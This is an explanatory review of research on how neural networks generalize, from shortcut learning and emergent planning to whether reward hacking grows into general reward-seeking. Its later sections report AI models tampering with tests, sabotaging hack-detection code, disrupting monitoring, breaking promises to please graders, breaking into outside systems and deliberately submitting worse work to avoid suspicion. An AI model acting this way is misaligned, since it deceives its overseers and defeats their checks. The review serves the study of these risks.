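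Larger networks did worse on rare groups only with the extra weighting. Under ordinary training, networks of every size did badly on these groups. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested ordinary training more widely and found that larger networks did no worse on rare groups. Among networks pretrained on other data, larger ones did better on these groups in two datasets, one of birds and one of sentence pairs.

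Larger language models still learn shortcuts. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) taught facts to three OLMo 2 models, using a different sentence pattern for each subject area. When they put the facts into another area's pattern, accuracy fell from over 90 percent to 42 percent for the 1-billion-parameter model, 51 percent for the 7-billion model and 40 percent for the 13-billion model.

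*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found similar rules in leading models from late 2025. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Small changes in wording could change the answer. The model answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 tries and to "Would 2+5=7?" in none of 20.

They also compared three sizes of Tülu 3, an open model, all trained on the same example answers. The smallest, with 8 billion weights, picked up accidental patterns most consistently, such as giving shorter answers in Malay than in English, but the versions with 70 and 405 billion weights had clearly learned them too. A larger network can represent a better rule, but training moves it toward that rule only if the worse rule scores lower during training.

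### More varied data

Varied data can penalize a shortcut by including cases that it gets wrong. Tülu 3's developers published its training data, so Murray and colleagues could trace one of the model's errors to specific examples. About 250 examples had taught the model to correct false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers added questions based on true claims about inventions to the training data, false denials became rarer.

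More varied training data can help models resist shortcuts that nobody has identified. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that read both pictures and text on 124 misleading patterns, and found that even the best models often relied on them. Further training on artificial examples helped the models resist patterns that were not in those examples, but it lowered their overall performance, as one would expect if the misleading cues are usually right in ordinary pictures.

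A large dataset can still lack the kind of variety that matters. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a network with 270 million weights that plays chess at grandmaster level without search. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, its play drops closer to amateur level.

### Longer training

Sometimes a network that seems to have finished learning switches to a better solution much later, which researchers call grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a small transformer that learned to add modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000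 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

By then the network had a general algorithm. It represents numbers as angles on a circle, adds the angles, and gives each possible answer c to the problem a + b a score of roughly

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

summed over five frequencies k. Leaving out the different strengths of the five waves, the scores for the right answer and for one that is off by 8 are:

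| Frequency k | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **5.00** |
| Off by 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The first wave alone barely distinguishes the two answers, but the sum of the waves distinguishes them easily. Llama 3's arithmetic rules also combine weak evidence, so combining it does not in itself make a method shallow. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance.

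The switch was also more gradual than it looked. The network first memorized the training pairs, then slowly built the general algorithm while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped only when weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, removed the memorized answers. Without weight decay or similar regularization, the network did not grok.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, one explanation of grokking is that the memorized and general solutions compete, and the general one is more efficient under weight decay. This explanation correctly predicted that a network can also lose the general solution. The review also reports grokking outside artificial arithmetic tasks. However, a list of memorized answers is not a heuristic, so grokking alone doesn't show that longer training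 removes heuristics.

### Learning from the exceptions

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (July 2026) trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even. A possible shortcut was to check only the largest number. Chou and Hoang varied how often this shortcut gave the right answer in training, then tested the networks on 2,048 cases where it was always wrong. The table shows how many of 30 networks got all of these cases right at some point in training, by number of layers and attention heads.

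| Shortcut right in training | One layer, one head | Two layers, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| 90% | 0 | 16 | 23 |

A more reliable shortcut trapped the one-layer networks but helped the two-layer ones move past it. Chou and Hoang attribute this to saturation. Once a network has fully learned the shortcut, the examples that follow it produce little error and hardly change the weights, while the exceptions still produce large errors and drive further learning. At 90 percent reliability, the average exception pulled on the weights about 9 times as strongly as the average ordinary one in the one-layer, one-head networks, and about 17 times as strongly in the two-layer, two-head networks.

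A ratio of 9 to 1 would also arise if training had stalled. Suppose that a network gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 90 percent. Each ordinary example then pulls the network toward that answer with a strength of 0.1, and each exception pulls it away with a strength of 0.9. If nine in every ten examples are ordinary, the two pulls cancel, because each totals 0.9. The network can then improve only by finding something that distinguishes the exceptions, which a second layer seems to make easier.

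The shortcut may also have helped for another reason. To use it, a network has to learn which numbers are odd, and the correct rule requires the same knowledge. At 50 percent, no number on its own helps predict the answer, so learning which numbers are odd is harder. Chou and Hoang report correlations and have not yet tested their mechanism by intervening on it.

The effect of depth also varied by task, and a one-layer network did best in one of the four. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached a perfect score at 90 percent, but 15 of them later lost it.

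Saturation can remove a shortcut only if the training data contain exceptions to it. The original CoinRun training levels had none, and training longer on the same levels would not have added any.

### A plan inside a Sokoban network

Some networks learn to plan without being programmed to. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in search procedure or model of the game.

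The researchers looked for plans with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, a probe predicted in which direction the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Probes given only the board did far worse, so the network had computed much of this information itself. The predicted pushes formed routes between boxes and targets. The network extended these routes from both ends and sometimes abandoned one that turned out to be impossible.

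Bush and colleagues also altered the plan to check that the network uses this information. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one, and changed the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and to point the first step along the long one. With this change in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 percent of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 percent. Random changes of similar size had the same effects in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of attempts.

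In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on hard standard levels. Changing a box's planned direction made the agent push it in the new direction 49 percent of the time on average. If the researchers stopped intervening, the agent usually returned to a better plan. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with at least 90 percent accuracy.

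The agent also sometimes walked in circles before pushing anything, although every step reduced its reward. When Taufeeque and colleagues let the network compute for six extra steps at the start, about 75 percent of these early circles disappeared, so the circling probably served mainly to gain time for planning. They found no sign that the network gives each plan a value and chooses the best, though they have little confidence in this negative result.

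Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. Local filters extend a route one square at a time. An obstacle triggers a negative signal that travels back along the route, erasing the last few steps and letting another route take over. The filters for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so the network tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. This tendency is a rule of thumb that has become part of a planner. When the researchers strengthened the filters by a factor of 1.4, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

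### Look-ahead and caution in chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested the network alone on about 22,500 puzzles that a weaker version could not solve. They replaced the network's internal activity for one square with activity from a slightly different position. The effect was unusually large for the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. On average, replacing the activity for that square was enough to lower the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 percent, compared with 37 percent for the most important unrelated square.

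Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that carries information from this future square back to the square of the first move. In over 10 percent of the puzzles, setting a single number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, had nearly as large an effect. A simple probe identified the future move with 92 percent accuracy.

These puzzles were chosen to require look-ahead, and the network may not look ahead in every position. Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though both depend strongly on the position. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) also found in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* that it handles several tactical considerations in parallel.

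A learned preference can still override the look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move the network would choose after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had found the winning move but the network's final output was different. The winning line usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68 percent of these puzzles the network chose a quiet move instead. Look-ahead still worked in these positions, but the late layers favored safe play. When the researchers shifted the network's activity away from this preference, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

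### Are networks only collections of shallow rules?

The Sokoban and chess results refute the claim that trained networks never contain more than shallow rules. The abilities of AI systems in late 2026 also count against it. These systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires keeping many decisions consistent. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard a logic problem is, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The system could not have recalled the proof, because it was new, and a computer has checked it.

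Defenders of the claim can reply that many good heuristics may be enough. A system that writes out its work can use one rule to propose a step, another to spot a mistake and a third to decide what to try next. Shallow rules may combine in this way into a process that is not shallow. The Sokoban planner also consists of simple local operations.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) provides some support for this reply. Language models had to track the contents of boxes through a series of swaps. Without writing out the steps, no model with up to 14 billion weights did better than chance on four or more swaps. When Xin replaced one written step with a wrong one, larger models were more likely to continue from the error, so their answers depended on the steps. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading systems increasingly solve hard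 problems without visible reasoning.

Longer reasoning does not always lead to a better rule either. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best cue. When some models reasoned for longer, they gave more weight to sleep and stress, and their predictions got worse. A few solved examples largely corrected this.

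The reply accurately describes how some systems work, but it offers little reassurance about safety. If a system can find a new proof by combining heuristics, it can also find a new way to raise its score on a flawed measure. The fact that a system uses only heuristics would imply that it behaves moderately only if combining them could not lead to unfamiliar outcomes.

### What growth removes

Larger networks and more training make a policy less brittle where training exposes its mistakes. With enough exceptions in training, a capable network may replace a shortcut with a rule that works in more conditions. The shortcuts most likely to remain are those that never reduce reward in training, such as going right when the coin is always on the right.

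The case for stable moderation depends on limits, and larger networks and more training can remove these too. Leela's preference for safe play is one such limit. It probably helps in most positions, but in the overruled puzzles Leela's training target would put almost all the weight on the winning move. By that standard, caution in these puzzles is an error, and further training should tend to correct it. The same applies to an agent that stops early, asks for permission or ignores an unusual option, whenever doing otherwise would have earned more reward.

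Finding no search in a small policy is also weak evidence that its successors won't search, since the Sokoban network learned to plan from reward alone. Better planning toward an ordinary goal is enough to weaken a limit that gets in the way, so this is a concern even if reward-seeking does not increase.

Growth can make some limits more reliable if training includes cases where exceeding them lowers reward, just as exceptions helped the two-layer networks learn the correct rule. Developers would need such cases for each kind of excess they want to prevent, including kinds that only a more capable system could attempt.

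## Is reward hacking a local habit or the start of a general disposition?

Training corrects a learned rule only where the rule lowers reward. Reward hacking, or obtaining reward in a way the designers did not intend, earns extra reward, so training strengthens it. For example, a coding model may earn as much reward by interfering with the tests that score its work as by fixing the program. It might learn only a trick for one kind of task, or it might learn to look for whatever earns reward. In the second case, it could misbehave in new situations in ways that training never rewarded.

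### A trick or a motive

Reward hacking describes what a model does. Reward-seeking describes why, and means basing behavior on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the output, such as a program that runs tests or another network. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each combination:

| | No thought of reward | Acts on beliefs about reward |
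|---|---|---|
| Unintended behavior | An agent in a boat game spins in circles because this earned a high score | A coding model cheats on the tests because it expects a higher score |
| Intended behavior | A coding model simply solves the task | A coding model does not cheat because it expects a grader to catch it |

The model in the last cell behaves well only while it expects someone to check. Meinke argues that current models are mostly reward-seekers, unlike the boat, which had no concept of a grader.

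A narrow hack is a shortcut like those in earlier sections. A model that always skips the hardest tests ignores what the program is supposed to do, and this works wherever nobody checks for skipped tests. Reward-seeking relies on a different cue, which is what the grader is likely to score highly. In training, this cue has a validity close to 1 in every task, since the grader's verdict determines the reward. A learner that ranked cues by validity alone, as take-the-best does, would put it first. But the cue is not very available, because working out what the grader will score highly takes more ability than noticing a test that can be skipped.

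Varied training data exposes many shortcuts, but it may not expose the shortcut of anticipating the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that a model that correctly anticipates its grader can score as well as one that does what its developers intend, which leaves training nothing to correct. The difference appears only when the grader rewards something other than what the developers intend. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

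### When hacking spreads to other misbehavior

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models on examples of insecure code. Some of the models then gave malicious advice and asserted that humans should be enslaved, although the training examples contained neither. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a model changes in the same way when it learns to hack by earning reward rather than by imitating bad examples that people chose.

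Researchers first told a model about possible hacks, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents about them. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training, choosing tasks on which the hacks worked. As the model learned to hack, it also became more misaligned on tests unrelated to hacking. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' goals. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

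Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but much of its misalignment remained in agentic tasks. Its good behavior now depended on the format of the conversation.

Three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. With inoculation, the model still hacked almost whenever it could, but misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent, so hacking alone can't explain most of the wider misbehavior. It seems to matter more whether the model learns hacking as something forbidden, perhaps because it then generalizes from breaking one rule to breaking others.

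Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, with programming-contest problems that had three possible hacks. The models reliably learned to hack, but misalignment varied between models and between repeated runs. Yudelson and Ivanov note in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that the misalignment appeared mainly in two tests, which gave the model a chance to disrupt its monitoring or to frame a colleague. Overall misalignment scores reached only about 4 to 12 percent in the most affected models.

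One detail of the replication supports the idea that a model's understanding of the hack matters. When the researchers penalized models for moving too far from their original behavior, the models tended to hack without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Models trained without the penalty reasoned openly about the hack and became more misaligned.

### Hackers that behave well elsewhere

Yudelson and Ivanov's own experiment, published in July 2026, found even less spread. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wide range of coding tasks that allowed hacking. They gave the models no documents about hacks, so the models had to find them by trial and error. The tasks also required more than a handful of different hacks, whereas earlier studies had used one to three that worked every time.

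Both models began to hack frequently. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it started, while Kimi never wrote that it was going to cheat. The habit carried over to new environments, such as a chess game against a strong program, where the trained models cheated more often. In a task where the models could get more processors than they were allowed, GPT-OSS found hacks the researchers had not expected.

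But the models did not become malicious. They scored about zero on the six misalignment tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues used, with one exception. Kimi sometimes disrupted its monitoring, but it had also done so before training. The models also gave essentially no misaligned answers to the questions from Betley and colleagues' study.

The models also did not pursue reward very hard. They usually tried the first hack that occurred to them and then stopped. In one maze task, they could have read the files to learn how the program calculated the score. They seldom did, though they exploited the scoring method when they found it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. The gains were concentrated in tasks that resembled training or had an obvious scoring rule, whereas a general drive for reward should have produced gains wherever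 a score could be gamed.

Psychologists describe human heuristics similarly, as a collection of rules that each suit certain tasks. But the lack of persistence has other possible explanations. Nearly all the training tasks involved software, training may have been too short, and a small penalty for long answers may have discouraged exploration. The models may also have been unable to investigate an unfamiliar environment, in which case more capable models might hack more widely after the same training.

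It is unclear why these models behaved so much better than the one MacDiarmid and colleagues trained. Both developed emergent misalignment when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them to imitate bad examples, so they are not immune to it. One possibility is that documents about hacking teach a model to treat hacking as a single trait and to associate that trait with a malicious character. A model that discovers separate tricks for separate tasks may never form this association.

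Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to produce misalignment by reversing inoculation. Partway through training, they added a prompt that called hacking profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable. Hacking dropped briefly and then recovered, but the models did not become misaligned in other ways. If breaking an explicit rule were enough to corrupt a model's character, these models should have become more broadly misaligned. However, they were already practiced hackers when the prompt appeared, and they never mentioned it in their reasoning, so they may have learned to ignore the warning without treating hacking as forbidden.

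### Two copies with opposite beliefs

None of these experiments measures reward-seeking directly, because a model can hack without seeking reward and seek reward without hacking. Reading the model's reasoning is not enough to detect reward-seeking either. In tests meant to bring it out, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

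Højmark and colleagues therefore use the same logic as the cue-conflict tests. They give the grader and another authority, such as the user, opposite preferences and observe which one the model follows. Stating these preferences in the prompt would not work well, because a capable model may disbelieve them or recognize that it is being tested. GPT-5.5 did recognize a test, and then submitted code in the style users preferred.

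The researchers instead change what the model believes. They choose a harmless feature of programming style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. For each belief they want to teach, they generate about 4,600 documents that present it as fact, including news articles, memos and academic papers. They train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what the grader and users prefer, not how AI models behave, so the copies have no behavior to imitate.

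Both copies then do the same programming tasks. For a feature f, the grader gap is

R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f),

where G is the grader, D is the other authority, and R is how often the copy with those beliefs uses f. Suppose that the first copy uses double quotation marks in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent. The gap is then 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that cares equally about both authorities would have a gap of zero, and one that mainly serves users would have a negative gap.

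The second authority is essential because when the researchers taught models only one authority's preference in early experiments, the models attributed that preference to others too. A model might then adopt the grader's style because it predicts that users also like it.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-OSS to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The test usually identified the authority each version was trained to please, but the user-pleasing version slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original GPT-OSS already favored the grader.

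They then tested four snapshots of o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 copies of each snapshot, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew during training, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The model therefore became more responsive to graders in particular. But the increase was clear on only two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

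### Promises kept for the grader

Højmark and colleagues also applied the test to honesty. In one task, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain tool, and the model then finds that it can't finish without that tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

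| o3 snapshot | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Percentage points understate changes near 0 or 100 percent, where a rate has little room to move. When averaging gaps, the researchers therefore convert each rate to its log-odds before subtracting. On that scale, the two gaps in the table are 0.7 and 4.2. A second task, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

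The late snapshot had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the 87 percent does not mean that the documents made it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty cut the rate to 9 percent. That belief alone was enough to make the model keep its word, but the model would presumably stop if it came to believe that graders no longer cared about honesty, or that no grader was present.

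Models that had learned to hack also scored higher on the test. Redwood Research, a safety organization, supplied versions of GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to hack; Yudelson and Ivanov used the same two base models. On one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 points for the original GPT-OSS and 86 for the hacking version. For Kimi, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so a narrow trick is not enough to explain the rise.

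This seems to conflict with Yudelson and Ivanov's conclusion that their hackers had no general drive for reward, but the two studies demanded different things of the models. In the belief test, the model has already learned what the grader rewards and can easily change its quotation marks to match. In Yudelson and Ivanov's new environments, the models had to find out how the scoring worked, and they often didn't try. A model could readily satisfy criteria it has already learned and still be poor at discovering new ones. Its failure to pursue reward in the new environments would then reflect a limit on ability or effort, which further training might remove.

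*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a blog post from December 2026, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This kind of training uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as coding and mathematics problems. Olmo did not become more of a reward-seeker after it.

Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result is hard to interpret. They had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked, and their models did not always recall the planted beliefs during a task. But if researchers can always blame a failure on the recipe, the method is also hard to refute. A stronger replication would train a version of Olmo to please its grader and check that the test detects this. If the test does, the null result would be good evidence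 that the original Olmo doesn't seek reward. Both findings could then be right, because the o3 result comes from a single training run and the two models were trained differently.

### Why varied training may favor one strategy

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow because it can raise scores in almost any environment. *Physics of RL*, a blog post from early 2026, makes this argument more precise with a toy model. In each environment, the model can either use a local skill or reason about what the grader will reward. Reward makes the more successful approach more common, and each approach improves with use. The argument depends on how much practice in one environment carries over to others.

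As a simpler example with invented numbers, suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts, spread evenly over a number of environments. At first, the model reasons about the grader in 1 percent of attempts and uses a local trick in the rest. Practice with a local trick helps only in its own environment, but practice at reasoning about the grader helps in all of them.

| Environments | Practice behind each local trick | Practice behind the general strategy |
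|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 attempts | 100 attempts |
| 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | about 10 | 100 |

If equal practice makes the two approaches equally good, the general strategy has the advantage with more than 99 environments. Training then makes it more common, which gives it more practice and increases its lead. If the model had started by reasoning about the grader in only 0.1 percent of attempts instead of 1 percent, the turning point would be 999 environments. A strategy that starts ten times rarer thus needs about ten times as many environments to gain the advantage. The full model shows a similar relationship, with the turning point and the starting rate forming a nearly straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

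The result weakens if practice in one environment helps little in others. If only a tenth of the practice carried over, the turning point in the first example would rise from 99 environments to 981. If none carried over, variety would not help the general strategy.

The post warns against taking the details seriously. Its model assumes that learning to do a task directly does not help a reward-seeker do the same task, and it ignores the downsides of extra reasoning. A reader objected more broadly that arithmetic also generalizes well but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should favor any skill that many tasks share, including the skills developers want. It favors reward-seeking in particular only if thinking about the grader brings additional reward, as it does when the grader makes mistakes that a model can exploit.

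Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that training might favor several other motivations as much as reward-seeking, since it cannot distinguish between motivations that lead to the same rewarded behavior. Inoculation prompting may make training less likely to favor reward-seeking over the intended motivation. If the prompt permits hacking, a model that simply follows instructions can earn the full reward, just as a reward-seeker can.

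### Traits that spread by association

A trait can also become more common without earning any reward, if it tends to occur in answers that do. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to explain how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in the average of m = Cov(w, m)/w̄ + E[w · Δm]/w̄.

For a language model, m measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, w is how much training reinforces that answer, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term, selection, is positive when answers that show the trait more strongly receive more reinforcement. The second, transmission, covers changes in the trait itself as it passes to the next generation.

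Suppose that 10 percent of a model's answers mention the grader. Of these, 60 percent are correct, compared with 40 percent of the others, perhaps because more careful answers are more likely to mention the grader. If training reproduced only the correct answers, the average of w would be 0.42, and the covariance would be 0.06 − 0.42 × 0.10 = 0.018. The selection term is then 0.018/0.42, or about 4.3 percentage points, so 14.3 percent of the next answers would mention the grader. Training would have made these mentions more common even though they did nothing to make an answer correct.

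The researchers tested the equation while training a language model on school mathematics problems. The traits they tracked were patterns in the model's internal activity, and they didn't need to know what each pattern meant. In one experiment, they kept each answer's trait score fixed so only selection could change the average. The equation accurately described how the traits changed. A trait's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction it moved, but not with exactly how far or how fast, partly because that correlation can change during training.

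Researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed a related framework called trait selection decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait and not just its symptoms. The paper reports tests of the framework on several models and reinforcement learning methods.

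The experiments on hacking do not show whether varied training favors reward-seeking in practice. Training on Yudelson and Ivanov's varied tasks produced a toolkit, while o3 became more responsive to graders over a single training run. Neither study compared models given the same amount of training across different numbers of environments, so the effect of variety cannot be separated from the effect of more training.

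### Misbehavior that training never rewarded

If reward-seeking is a general disposition, it should sometimes lead to misbehavior that training never rewarded. As an example, Meinke cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By Meinke's account, models also took over an internal computing cluster used for evaluations. Training had surely rewarded neither action, so Meinke argues that the models took both in pursuit of a high score. This is an interpretation of one incident, and it does not show how common such behavior is.

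Højmark and colleagues cite two other cases. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos describes a model that gained access to the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. In tests by METR, an independent evaluator, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

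The first model evidently reasoned about who might check its work. The second may have done so too, but its high rate of cheating does not show this, because a large toolkit of tricks could produce the same rate.

Reward-seeking depends on the setting as well as the model. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in ordinary chat a model may rely on rules of thumb about what satisfies users, while in tasks that resemble its reinforcement learning it may reason about graders. They therefore measure reward-seeking over a particular range of tasks rather than treating it as something a model either has or lacks.

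A model could then have a general disposition to please graders in programming tasks, even in ways it had never practiced, and this disposition could still have little influence in conversation. Tests in one setting would not show how the model behaves in the other.

### Do good traits spread too?

If training on one bad behavior can change a model's character, training on good behavior might too. OpenAI tested this in 2026 by rewarding a model, as a small part of its reinforcement learning, for showing traits such as honesty, humility about what it knows, and openness to correction. The training used realistic conversations in fields such as health, education, law and engineering. These conversations put the traits under pressure, for example by giving the model a competing incentive.

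The model trained on these conversations did better than a model with the same amount of training without them on over 80 percent of more than 50 separate benchmarks of alignment and beneficial behavior. Good behavior can therefore spread beyond the situations in which a model learned it. This fits MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that varied safety training prevented misalignment that remained after chat training alone.

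The toy model offers two explanations, since honesty is also a strategy that can work in many environments. A model rewarded for honesty in many fields could learn to be honest or, less welcome, it could learn that graders reward honesty, and benchmarks reward both. To separate these explanations, researchers could give the belief test to models trained this way, after teaching one copy that graders have stopped rewarding honesty. The late o3 snapshot, which had no safety training, broke its promise only 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty.
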